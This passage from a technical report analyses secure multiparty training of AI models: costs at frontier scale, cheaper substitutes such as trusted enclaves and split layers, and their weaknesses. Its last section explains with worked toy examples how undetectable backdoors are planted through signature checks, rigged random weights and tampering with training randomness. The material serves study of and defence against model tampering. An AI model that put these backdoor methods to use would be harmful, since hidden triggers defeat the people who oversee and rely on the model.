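| Keller and Sun, 2022 | More accurate digit classifier | 3.5 hours |
| Piranha, 2022 | VGG image classifier | just over a day |
| VeilTune, 2026 | Adapter with 131,000 weights for a public language model | 2.5 hours |

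All these times are for honest-but-curious parties.

### What VeilTune's training steps cost

Xie and colleagues ran VeilTune on two servers with one A100 GPU each. They tested a fast network (3 gigabits per second, with a 0.8-millisecond round trip) and a slow one (200 megabits per second, with a 40-millisecond round trip). The table shows one training step on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. It leaves out the loss calculation, which adds almost nothing.

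| Part of the step | Traffic per party (GB) | Seconds, fast network | Seconds, slow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 0.7 | 4.9 | 35 |
| Softmax | 3.1 | 8.4 | 100 |
| GELU | 15.3 | 26.5 | 322 |
| Layer normalization | 0.6 | 3.8 | 40 |
| Backward pass | 2.9 | 9.5 | 90 |
| Adam and the check for damaged steps | 3.3 | 6.3 | 76 |
| Whole step | 25.9 | 59.6 | 664 |

The full run of 150 steps took 2.5 hours and 3.9 TB per party on the fast network, and 27.7 hours on the slow one. These times exclude the dealer's triples and other random values, which added 6.8 GB per step.

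GELU accounts for 59% of the traffic because the parties must compute it for thousands of values per token in every adapted block. The matrix products, which make up most of the computation in plaintext training, need few messages because the base weights are public.

The step takes only 11 times as long on the slow network, which has a fifteenth of the bandwidth and 50 times the delay. Bandwidth matters more than delay here because a step without the optimizer has 1,208 rounds, and even a full 40-millisecond round trip for each would add only 48 seconds.

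The 25.9 GB apparently counts traffic in both directions, because sending that much one way at 200 megabits per second would take 1,036 seconds, longer than the whole step took.

A batch of 32 reviews, at 17 tokens each, has about 544 tokens, so the parties process roughly nine tokens per second. In plaintext, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or two billion operations per token for a model of this size. A GPU that performs 100 trillion operations per second could in principle process about 50,000 tokens per second, over 5,000 times as many.

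#### Training all the weights

Xie and colleagues compare their 2.5 hours and 3.9 TB with the 65.9 hours and 67.4 TB that *SecP-Tuning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports for full fine-tuning, in which all the weights are secret and change during training. Both papers used the same model and network speed.

This comparison makes VeilTune's methods look more efficient than they are. In the full fine-tuning run, training stopped only after 1,000 steps without improvement in accuracy, while VeilTune stopped after 150 steps. The full run also used texts of 47 tokens, compared with VeilTune's average of 17. When Xie and colleagues removed all their improvements but kept the adapter, traffic per step rose by a factor of 2.4, much less than the 17-fold difference between the two runs.

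Traffic and computing time grow quickly with text length because the softmax covers every pair of tokens. With texts of 512 tokens, one step of full fine-tuning in *SecP-Tuning* needed 971 GB of traffic and about 13 minutes. (This is the sum of the stages in the paper's table, 792 seconds, though the paper gives a total of 652.) The backward pass and the optimizer took 73% of the 13 minutes. In VeilTune, the backward pass needs about a seventh of the forward pass's traffic, since it reuses stored values and multiplies by public weights.

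Training fewer weights doesn't always reduce the data needed for a step. Luo, Zhang and colleagues also tried training only a prompt, a short list of adjustable values placed before the text. Each step needed 1,116 GB, more than in full fine-tuning, because the parties still had to run the backward pass through the whole network and the prompt made the text longer.

### Scaling up to ten trillion tokens

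Developers rarely publish the details of their largest training runs. Meta did so for Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights. Training used about 15.6 trillion tokens, 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and 31 million GPU-hours (about 78 days on 16,384 GPUs). The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cost about $490 million to train. Models in production have since passed a trillion weights, according to Das and colleagues.

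VeilTune's figures give a first estimate for a run of this kind. Dividing 25.9 GB by 544 tokens gives about 48 MB per token. The other three tasks give similar figures, between 40 and 52 MB. Ten trillion tokens would therefore need about 4.8 × 10²⁰ bytes per party. If half of this travels in each direction, the transfer would take:

| Link speed in each direction | Time |
|---|---|
| 3 gigabits per second, as in VeilTune's fast network | 20,000 years |
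| 400 gigabits per second, a fast data-center connection | 150 years |
| 100 terabits per second | 7 months |

The last speed is a substantial part of the capacity of a new transatlantic cable.

#### Why the real cost would be higher

This estimate is for a network as small as VeilTune's. In each block, RoBERTa-large computes GELU for 4,096 values per token, and VeilTune does this on shares in eight blocks. Llama 3.1 has 126 blocks and applies a similar function to 53,248 values in each, which is about 200 times as many per token. At VeilTune's rate, this function alone would require transferring 5.8 GB per token, or 5.8 × 10²² bytes for ten trillion tokens. That would take 73 years at 100 terabits per second.

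Updating the weights with Adam adds more communication. VeilTune sends 3.3 GB per step to update 131,000 weights, or about 25 kilobytes per weight. Most of this traffic comes from the comparisons with 41 powers of two that it uses to compute inverse square roots. At the same rate, each update of 405 billion weights would require about 10 petabytes. Plain gradient descent would avoid this traffic because its update requires no messages.

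Several other costs are missing as well:

- A language model in training predicts every next token, with a softmax over a vocabulary that often has more than 100,000 entries. VeilTune's classifier chooses among a few words at one position in each text.
- The base weights would be secret, so every matrix product would need triples and messages.
- The dealer's triples, or the work of making them without a dealer, would come on top.
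- Preventing truncation failures on longer texts would add traffic.

More bandwidth would not shorten the delay between rounds. VeilTune needs about 150 rounds per adapted block, so 126 blocks would need about 19,000 rounds per step. If each round takes 20 milliseconds, half of a 40-millisecond round trip, the delays add up to more than six minutes per step. Training on ten trillion tokens would take 625,000 steps with batches of 16 million tokens, the largest that Meta used for Llama 3.1. The message delays alone would total 7.5 years.

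The waiting time would fall to 55 days if a round trip took 0.8 milliseconds. Light in optical fiber covers about 80 kilometers and back in that time, so the parties would have to keep their machines within that distance of each other. If the parties were states, some might have to operate and guard their machines on another state's territory.

Computation would remain expensive even if messages were free and instantaneous. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that running small networks with CrypTen, the software VeilTune is built on, took 50 to 200 times as long as ordinary computation, even with a single party and no network. At that ratio, a training run that costs $490 million in plaintext would cost each party between about $25 billion and $98 billion. The ratio may be lower for the large matrix products of a frontier model, but nobody has measured it at that scale.

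#### What could lower the cost

A network designed for MPC could avoid much of the traffic. VeilTune's GELU needs about 1,000 bytes per value, while the comparison used in ReLU needs 432 bytes on 64-bit shares and only 88 on 16-bit ones. Using ReLU and shorter numbers could therefore cut the traffic for the most data-heavy function several-fold, if the network still learned well.

Function secret sharing reduces online traffic further. *FuseFSS* needs roughly a sixth of the traffic of VeilTune's forward pass per token and block, but it only runs models that are already trained, and their weights are public by default. Its keys come to about 290 MB per token, so much of the burden moves to preprocessing, and the parties would have to store the keys until they needed them.

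If such methods together reduced traffic a hundredfold, sending the data at 100 terabits per second would take about nine months instead of 73 years. The parties would still need to do the extra computation and wait for each round.

### The price of catching cheaters

All these estimates assume honest-but-curious parties. The clearest measurements of what malicious security adds come from two tasks other than training. Yuca and colleagues averaged updates to a traffic-sign classifier with 1.7 million weights. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* measured the time needed to verify that small changes to an image cannot change a small digit classifier's answer. For each task, the protocols being compared ran in the same software.

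| Task and setting | Honest-but-curious | Malicious | Ratio, time | Ratio, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, honest majority | 1,149 s, 0.11 GB | 1,522 s, 0.40 GB | 1.3 | about 4 |
| Averaging, dishonest majority | 1,370 s, 31 GB | 6,234 s, 286 GB | 4.6 | about 9 |
| Verification, dishonest majority | 183 s, 1.26 TB | 586 s, 10.88 TB | 3.2 | about 9 |

With an honest majority, catching cheaters is fairly cheap. With a dishonest majority, nearly all the traffic in the averaging task comes from preprocessing.

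Averaging is a poor stand-in for training because it doesn't multiply secrets together. Much of the time in this experiment went into bringing the clients' inputs into the protocol. Yuca and colleagues also implemented a shortcut in which the clients made the shares themselves, but only for the honest-but-curious protocols, which then took only 20 to 26 seconds. Compared with these faster versions, the maliciously secure protocols took 74 times as long with an honest majority and over 240 times as long with a dishonest majority.

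The verification task does include multiplications and comparisons, so it is closer to training. If its ratios applied to VeilTune, the SST-2 run would take about 8 hours and 34 TB per party. Removing the dealer would add to this.

Designing a protocol for a specific task can reduce overhead by more than malicious security adds. The system in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* completed the same verification in 4.3 seconds with 113 MB of online traffic, using function secret sharing and a dealer. It protects only against honest-but-curious parties, and the paper leaves a version secure against malicious parties to future work.

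### Running the finished model on shares

If the parties never reconstruct the weights, every answer carries a similar overhead. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ran LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, across three honest-but-curious servers. Given an eight-token prompt, the system took just under five minutes to generate one token.

Das and colleagues collected figures for models with 7 to 13 billion weights and projected them to 405 billion. Each row has its own hardware, network and security assumptions.

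| System | Time per token, 7–13 billion weights | Traffic per token | Projected time, 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, two parties and a dealer | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | 6 minutes |
| PUMA, three parties | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee, two parties | 14 minutes | 5.6 GB | 13 hours |
| NEXUS, homomorphic encryption | 52 seconds in batches of 32, 28 minutes alone | not given | 44 minutes in batches, 23 hours alone |

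PUMA's 164 seconds is the time to generate each token after the first. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes 23 hours. The same answer from a model with 405 billion weights would take nearly two months. The time per token is much longer than in training because these systems generate tokens one at a time, whereas a training step processes all its tokens at once.

SIGMA's time excludes delivering its keys. For a model with 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues project 115 seconds of online computation but about 20 minutes to deliver 1.4 TB of keys over a connection of 9.4 gigabits per second. They estimate the total overhead of running a model of this size at 1,000 to 100,000 times that of plaintext.

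Progress has mostly consisted of making small models faster. The largest model of conventional design that anyone has run with full cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, and that maximum has not increased since 2024. Das and colleagues found improved protocols in 49 of the 62 systems, but simpler functions, faster hardware, batching or different accounting always contributed to the main speedup too. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of ways to secure AI services, most tests still use models about the size of BERT, which has a few hundred million weights at most.

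### What parties can afford now

Parties can feasibly train a small network, such as an image classifier, jointly from the first step. No party ever sees the weights, but the network can do only a narrow task.

One variant reduces the work done under MPC by using a ready-made transformer to turn each example into a list of features, then training only a small network on those features under MPC. *PriFT* (Ma, Makri and Zisaric, 2026) describes a fully private version and one that decrypts the true and predicted labels during training, which is about three times faster. The transformer stays outside joint control in both versions. The faster version also reveals the small network's predictions for each example, and attacks on earlier fine-tuning protocols showed that such predictions can help someone copy a model.

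Training an adapter on a public base gives the parties a more capable model, but in VeilTune the jointly trained adapter contains only about 0.04% of the weights. Anyone can read and run the rest, and whoever trained the base decided what it learned. The parties can inspect the base, but training the adapter does not change it.

Some systems with similar designs let one party control the training. In Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann's *SPRINT*, two servers run a model in which only the adapter is secret and about 99% of the weights are public. This makes it up to 1.6 times faster than an earlier system, but the model owner trains the adapter alone in plaintext. *SecP-Tuning* keeps the whole base model in shares, but the data owner chooses and updates the prompt alone. Avoiding the backward pass reduced its requirements to 8.8 hours and 14.2 TB on SST-2.

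The parties could also jointly train all the weights of a large model for a short final stage, after one of them or a contractor has done most of the training in plaintext. The full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large shows this is possible for a model with 355 million weights. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, a final stage of 100 million tokens would require about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ bytes of communication for the GELU-like function. That would take 67 days at 400 gigabits per second, or about a week over ten such links. Adam could require even more communication than this function if the stage had many steps, so the parties would probably need a simpler optimizer. Nobody has tried joint training at this scale.

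Such a stage would cover only the last 100 million tokens, or 0.001%, of a run of ten trillion. Whoever did the earlier training, such as the contractor in Forethought's plan, could keep a copy of the model from just before the handover and finish training it alone. Anything planted in the model before the handover might also survive the final stage.

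## Cheaper substitutes and what they assume

MPC makes training thousands of times slower, so developers have looked for faster ways to prevent any one party from controlling a jointly trained model. They can give each participant only some of the layers, train inside chips that hide their contents from the machine's owner, or let participants train separately and combine the results in masked form. These methods rest on different assumptions from MPC, and some leave the weights readable, though developers often describe them in much the same words.

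### Splitting the model by layer

Large networks rarely fit on one GPU, so developers often split them into stages, each a block of consecutive layers. Each stage sends its outputs, called activations, to the next stage, and gradients travel back. If the stages run on different participants' machines, each participant holds only part of the model.

But unlike the holder of a secret share, the holder of a layer can read every weight in it. It could also collect the other layers by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under a new name until it has served in every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense against this, in which neighboring stages regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. The paper comes from Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet.

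Suppose each stage has a single weight. Stage 1 multiplies its input by 2 and stage 2 multiplies by 3, so the network multiplies by 6. Stage 1 generates a random number, say 5, and sends it to stage 2. Stage 1 then multiplies its weight by 5, stage 2 divides its weight by 5, and both delete the number. They later do the same with 4 and then with 2.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
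| Start | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| After the change by 5 | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| After the change by 4 | 40 | 0.15 | 6 |
| After the change by 2 | 80 | 0.075 | 6 |
| Stage 1 after the first change, stage 2 after the third | 10 | 0.075 | 0.75 |

An attacker with the mismatched pieces in the last row needs the missing factor, 8. If the attacker held stage 2 during the third change, it knows the 2 but not the 4. An attacker that moved from stage 1 to stage 2 between two consecutive changes would know the whole factor, so newcomers have to wait for two changes before joining.

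In a real network, the random number is an invertible matrix T. If one stage ends with the weight matrix V and the next begins with U, the stages replace them with

V ← VT and U ← T⁻¹U

The product VU stays the same because T and T⁻¹ cancel. Long and colleagues mainly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activations without changing their length. With other matrices, rounding errors can grow exponentially with the number of changes.

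Transformers make the attack harder. Each layer adds its input to its output, and this shortcut needs a matrix that depends on the changes at both ends of the layer. An attacker therefore can't align the stages one boundary at a time and needs all of them from within three consecutive changes. Suppose it controls a fraction p of the machines, and the network has s stages with R copies of each. Over K changes, its chance of success is roughly

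(K − 2)(3pR)ˢ

With ten stages, ten copies of each and 1,000 changes, an attacker with 0.1% of the machines has about a one in two trillion chance of collecting the whole model. Without the changes, the same attacker would almost certainly collect it.

#### What the tests found

Long and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on 1.9 billion tokens. With orthogonal matrices, the final loss was within 0.01 of ordinary training, and changing the matrices every 100 steps made training 1.6% slower. In a finished model, changing them every 30 seconds added a delay of about 3%.

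They also tested whether mismatched pieces would save an attacker any work. They altered the one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 so that no two neighboring layers fit together, which made it perform about as badly as an untrained network. They then retrained it until its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell to 20. This took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that perplexity from scratch. But every layer was its own stage in this test. With several layers per stage, there would be fewer mismatches to repair, so retraining might take less computation.

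An attacker could also try to calculate the missing factor. In the example, if it sends the number 1 through stage 1 after the first change and again after the third, it gets 10 and 80, a ratio of 8. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the attacker would have to send the same input through the network both times, which they say a protocol can easily prevent.

All the experiments were simulations on a single machine. The security argument requires that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls more than a small fraction of the machines.

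#### Two or three large parties

This last assumption fails for a small group of companies or states. If three parties each own a third of the machines, and the protocol assigns machines at random to ten stages with ten copies each, a given party has a 98% chance of holding at least one copy of any given stage and an 84% chance of holding all ten stages at the same moment. A party that holds all ten can copy the model, since pieces from the same moment fit together.

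Each party could instead run fixed stages of the network. Each would then always see the same third of the weights. Two colluding parties would see two thirds, and could keep those layers and train replacements for the rest. Long and colleagues mention this attack but do not measure the resources it would take.

With two parties, the random changes add almost no protection because both parties know every matrix used at the boundary between them. If one party secretly records these matrices, it can align its half with a copy of the other half stolen at any time.

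#### Altering one's own layers

A participant computes the updates to its own layers in plaintext, so it can see those weights and change them however it likes. The cheating server in the attacks by Jagielski and colleagues, by contrast, had to add errors without seeing the weights. A participant can also send false activations to the next stage.

Unextractable Protocol Models do not prevent this. Long and colleagues assume that a separate system verifies everyone's work. Participants that hold the same stage can check one another by repeating the calculations, but if one party owns every copy of a stage, nobody else can check its work.

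#### What Pluralis has trained since

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* notes that most decentralized training gives participants different data rather than different parts of the model, and names Pluralis as a notable exception. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, the company's largest run by number of tokens. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, 330 contributed machines and a smaller number of Pluralis's own trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. They processed about 170,000 tokens per second, compared with roughly nine for VeilTune's two GPUs. For the same computing capacity, the Pluralis run was 63% as fast as a data-center run.

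Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights." This is true of the contributors, who could join only the middle stages. But Pluralis could read the whole model, because it ran the first and last stages alone, had four machines in each middle stage and saved the checkpoints.

The run also seems not to have used the random changes. It used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which is incompatible with them. After a rotation, a weight's gradient is a mixture of old gradients, such as 0.6g₁ + 0.8g₂. Squaring it produces a term in g₁g₂, but Adam keeps averages only of the squared gradients, not of such products. Long and colleagues avoided this problem by using Muon, which keeps only an average of the gradients themselves. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* does not list Unextractable Protocol Models among the research behind the system. The page also reports a later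 test run, Pluralis-13B, which processed 62.4 billion tokens in September 2026.

Pluralis Research's Agora checks that newcomers run unmodified software, but the company has no control over their machines afterwards. Copies of the same model stage regularly average their weights, which dilutes a tampered copy's errors but also spreads them to the other copies. Defenses against participants who join to disrupt training are "not yet implemented," according to *Agora*, an overview on the company's website.

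### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. If the parties trust the enclave, it can act as the imaginary trustee and train the model at nearly normal speed.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the two main mechanisms, encrypted memory and attestation. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the host's operating system never receives, and it detects tampering. Attestation lets outsiders check what is running inside. Joint training could work as follows:

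1. The parties agree on a training program and calculate its digital fingerprint.
2. The host loads the program into an enclave. The processor measures the loaded software and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The GPU provides a similar report about itself.
3. Each party checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with its own. If they match, it sends its data through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
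4. The program trains the model and encrypts it under a key that the parties hold in shares.

Attestation identifies the program but does not show whether the training data are harmless. The host can also switch the machine off at any time.

#### Whom the parties have to trust

The parties have to trust the chip makers to design secure chips, protect the signing keys and never certify a fake chip. For states, this trust is partly political, because Intel and NVIDIA, which made the processors and GPUs in these tests, are American companies. The other founders in Forethought's plan want protection against American defection, but they would be relying on companies under American jurisdiction for it.

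They also have to trust everyone with physical access, because data inside the GPU and its attached memory are in plaintext (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*). NVIDIA's Hopper chips also leave the links between GPUs unencrypted, while the newer Blackwell chips encrypt them.

Encrypted memory does not reliably stop someone who can open the server. In 2025, academic researchers placed inexpensive devices between processors and their memory modules and recovered secret keys, including keys for signing attestations. An attacker with a signing key can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave, and the other parties would send their data to it. Rival parties would therefore have to guard the machines together throughout training. Guards would not stop side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such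 as timing. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA excludes these attacks from the threats its system is meant to withstand.

#### How much it slows training

Lee and colleagues found that with protection, training steps on four GPUs took on average eight times as long, and up to 41.6 times. GPUs that train together must combine their gradients at every step, and each exchange requires encryption and decryption. The largest model they tested, a version of GPT-2, needed 1,704 such operations per step. It also processed only one example per GPU at a time, so there was little computation to overlap with the delay.

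These figures come from encryption routines that Lee and colleagues wrote themselves for Hopper chips, because NVIDIA had not released its software for protected training on several GPUs. Tests of NVIDIA's actual system found a much smaller slowdown.

| Test | GPUs | Task | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4 Hopper, emulated protection | Training, average of several models | 700% |
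| Asad and Grunseid | 8 Blackwell | Training, models with 41–43 billion weights | 11–13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 Blackwell | Training with 8-bit numbers | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 Hopper | Fine-tuning all weights / an adapter | 22% / 48% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 Blackwell | Fine-tuning all weights / an adapter | 27% / 42% |

Verma and Drean report lost throughput, which is shown in the table as extra time. They ran each test only once with protection and once without, and their company, Tinfoil, runs AI models in enclaves commercially. Adapter training slows by a larger proportion because each step involves less computation, while much of the fixed overhead remains.

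All these tests used a single machine, but a frontier run needs thousands. Asad and Grunseid explain that protected GPUs can't send data directly to GPUs in other machines. The data have to pass through the CPU and an encrypted connection that carries about 10 gigabytes per second, a fifth as fast as a 400-gigabit link. They did not measure how much this would slow a larger run.

#### Combining enclaves with MPC

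Parties who do not fully trust the chips can run MPC inside enclaves. *SENTRA* (Zarezadeh, Eisoldt and colleagues, 2026) stores both the training data and the model as secret shares in several enclaves. An attacker who breaks into one enclave finds only shares, and parties who want to pool their shares must first break into their own enclaves.

All the enclaves must pass a joint attestation before any receives shares. SENTRA also prevents a host from secretly restoring an old version of the stored shares, and it can issue new shares when machines join or leave. Recovery from a failed machine takes about 8 seconds.

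Zarezadeh and colleagues report an overhead of only 8.3% for SENTRA with hardware enclaves. This appears to be the overhead of adding enclaves to SENTRA's MPC protocol, not the slowdown relative to plaintext training. Without enclaves, SENTRA trains 1.29 times as fast as CrypTen, the MPC software on which VeilTune is built. SENTRA therefore adds a second layer of protection to MPC but does little to speed it up.

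Using an enclave only as the dealer that supplies triples would reduce overhead, but the parties would have to trust the enclave as they would any other dealer.

### Federated learning with secure aggregation

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting change in weights to a server. The server averages these updates and sends the new model to everyone. Updates can reveal training data, so participants may hide them with secure aggregation, which shows the server only their sum.

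A common method masks the updates with random numbers that cancel out in the total, as in refreshing shares.

| | Party A | Party B | Party C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| A and B agree on 30 | +30 | −30 | | 0 |
| B and C agree on 41 | | +41 | −41 | 0 |
| A and C agree on 17 | +17 | | −17 | 0 |
| Sent to the server | 49 | 16 | 43 | 8 |

The server learns that the updates add up to 8 but not who contributed what. With only two participants, each can find the other's update by subtracting its own from the total. With three, any two can pool their updates and find the third's in the same way.

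Secure aggregation masks each participant's update, but every participant normally receives the whole model after each round and can copy it. POSEIDON is an exception because it keeps the weights encrypted throughout. Masking also makes tampering harder to trace, since the server can't inspect any single update.

The overhead is modest because the parties train in plaintext and compute only the averages securely, as in the traffic-sign experiment by Yuca and colleagues.

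### Comparing the guarantees

For two or three large parties, trusted hardware is the only inexpensive option that could keep all of them from reading the weights. It works only as long as the chips are secure and nobody tampers with the machines.

| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can alter them unnoticed | What the parties must trust | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | Any group above the threshold | The same group, or any single party if the protocol has no checks | That colluders stay at or below the threshold, and usually a hardness assumption | Over 5,000 times for VeilTune, compared with an ideal plaintext run |
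| Layers split among participants, with random changes | Each participant reads its own layers; anyone present in all stages at about the same time reads everything | Each participant, in its own layers, unless others check its work | That nobody controls many machines, and that a separate system verifies the work | 1.6% more time, in a simulation |
| Trusted hardware | Anyone who breaks the enclave | Anyone who breaks the enclave | The chip makers and everyone with physical access | 11–48% more time on eight GPUs in one machine |
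| SENTRA | Anyone who breaks into enough enclaves | Not reported | That most enclaves hold, or that their owners do not collude | Similar to MPC, plus 8.3% for the enclaves |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Every participant | Any participant, through its own update | That the other participants do not pool their updates, and that nobody misuses its copy | 20 seconds to 104 minutes per round in the traffic-sign experiment |

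## Which ways of planting behavior joint training closes and which it leaves open

A maliciously secure MPC protocol lets no small group read or alter the weights. It is tempting to conclude that nobody can plant anything in a model trained this way:

1. The protocol computes exactly the training program that the parties agreed on.
2. No party can read or alter the weights during training.
3. Therefore, no party can have planted any behavior in the model.

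The conclusion also depends on three other premises: the random numbers used in training are really random, the training data doesn't teach a planted behavior, and the agreed program, including any model it starts from, is harmless. Joint training can secure the randomness, but it does little about the data or the program.

### Editing the weights

The most direct way to plant a behavior is to write it into the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied what a dishonest trainer can hide in the weights in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company builds in a backdoor, then sells loan applicants instructions for changing a few digits in their applications to guarantee approval.

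A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one by sending it inputs and looking at the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart even with a full description of the model, including every weight.

The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the original model. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the check sets the output. Otherwise, the original model does.

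In a toy version, the message m is the loan amount in whole thousands of dollars, and the signature s is the amount's last two digits. The check approves the loan if dividing s³ by 33 leaves a remainder of m. The trainer's secret is that the remainder of m⁷ divided by 33 is always a valid s. For a loan of about $4,000, m is 4, and 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16. A request for $4,016 therefore passes, since 16³ is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. Someone who sees this approval still doesn't know that a loan of about $5,000 needs the digits 14.

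Anyone could break the toy version by trying all the possible endings. Real signature schemes use far larger numbers and scramble the message first. Without the secret key, nobody can then find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The signature check may still be visible in the weights, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider it easy to find by inspection. But nobody can inspect weights that exist only as shares, so black-box undetectability would be enough to hide a backdoor in a jointly held model.

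Joint training stops a single party from installing such a check. That party would have to set many weights to exact values, but it doesn't know their current values and can only shift its own shares. With the tags described earlier, the other parties detect a shift with near certainty before they open any result. Without the tags, a cheating server can still plant simpler backdoors by adding errors. A group large enough to reconstruct the weights can edit them freely.

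### Tampering with the randomness

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that doesn't require editing the trained model. The trainer runs the honest algorithm on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. The trainer could therefore give a client a valid proof that it executed every step correctly, even though the model has a backdoor.

The construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron multiplies the input by random weights, adds a random offset and takes the cosine. Training adjusts only the output weights, which combine the cosines into a score whose sign decides the class.

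The trainer picks a secret key, which is a list of changes to the input. It then draws the random weights so that adding the key shifts every neuron by almost exactly a half-integer number of turns, such as 0.5 or 1.5. Half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine. In the example below, the input is (0.3, 0.5), the key is (1, 2) and the offsets are zero.

| Random weights | Turns before | Cosine before | Turns after adding the key | Cosine after |
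|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, −0.2 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.67 | −0.48 |
| −0.7, 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.59 | −0.84 |
| 1.3, 0.1 | 0.44 | −0.93 | 1.94 | 0.93 |

Every cosine changes sign, so the score does too, whatever output weights training found. The same key works on every input. Anyone could spot the pattern in the weights if each neuron had only two inputs, but with many inputs, telling such weights from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers also use these problems as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The backdoor therefore stays hidden even from someone who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

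Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, needed only two standard Python numerical libraries to build this construction. They ran statistical tests on the weights and the model's behavior and found no difference from a clean model. A few tests can't rule out a better one, so the claim of undetectability still depends on the lattice assumption.

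The construction has serious limits:

- It covers networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay frozen. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar one for a layer of ReLU neurons.
- Most networks train all their layers, and nobody has shown that these white-box backdoors would survive that.
- Anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other and obtain the key.
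- The key may not be worth much. According to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, people without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better.

#### A backdoor in the first layer of a deep network

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks. Their backdoored training procedure differs from the honest one only in how it draws the random numbers for the first layer.

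This layer multiplies n inputs by a matrix of random numbers and returns a much shorter list of m values. The trainer picks a key z of 1s and −1s, then draws each row of the matrix so that its dot product with z is almost zero. With the key (1, −1, 1, 1), for instance, a suitable row is (0.8, 1.3, −0.4, 0.9), because 0.8 − 1.3 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 0. Adding the key to an input then hardly changes the first layer's output, and because the later layers receive only that output, the network's final output hardly changes either.

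The holder of the key can therefore alter any input substantially while the network treats it as almost the same. This could let someone disguise an image from a system that looks for close matches, or make two different images count as the same one, which is a different power from choosing the output.

An ordinary random matrix of this shape almost certainly has such keys too, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A key's existence is therefore not evidence of tampering. A detector's advantage is how much more often it flags a backdoored model than a clean one. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that for a layer that compresses n inputs to m values, no detector's advantage can exceed √(m/n), up to constant and logarithmic factors, even with all the weights and unlimited computing power. For 10,000 inputs and 100 values, √(m/n) is 0.1.

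The proof needs three restrictions:

- The first layer is a compressing random matrix, and training never changes it.
- The rest of the network neither magnifies nor shrinks differences by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of an image.

In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer compressed 784 inputs to 256 values, so √(m/n) was 0.57 and the theorem guaranteed little secrecy. In separate tests on single matrices with 100 inputs, the planted key gave an output of around 10⁻¹⁰, while the best competing method reached 0.03. The proof does not rule out all detectors for keys this strong, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that efficient ones would still fail.

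Neither construction covers a language model trained in the usual way, with all its weights changing at every step. But both show that a program can run correctly on clean data and still produce a model with planted behavior.

#### Other random choices

Training uses randomness for more than setting the starting weights. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys the other uses and what an attacker could do with each.

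| Random choice | Possible effect of tampering |
|---|---|
| Order and composition of batches | Backdoors, lower accuracy, unfair treatment of some groups |
| Random changes to training images, such as crops and color shifts | Backdoors that preserve overall accuracy |
| Starting weights | Slower training, lower accuracy |
| Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training | The model fails to learn certain classes |

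If the parties toss coins for the starting weights but let one member shuffle the data, that member can still plant behavior through the order of the data. Prabhu and colleagues found common software that sets its random seed from a fixed piece of text or the system clock. A party that can predict or influence such a seed can try out the training run beforehand and choose a favorable time to start the real one.

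#### Tossing coins together

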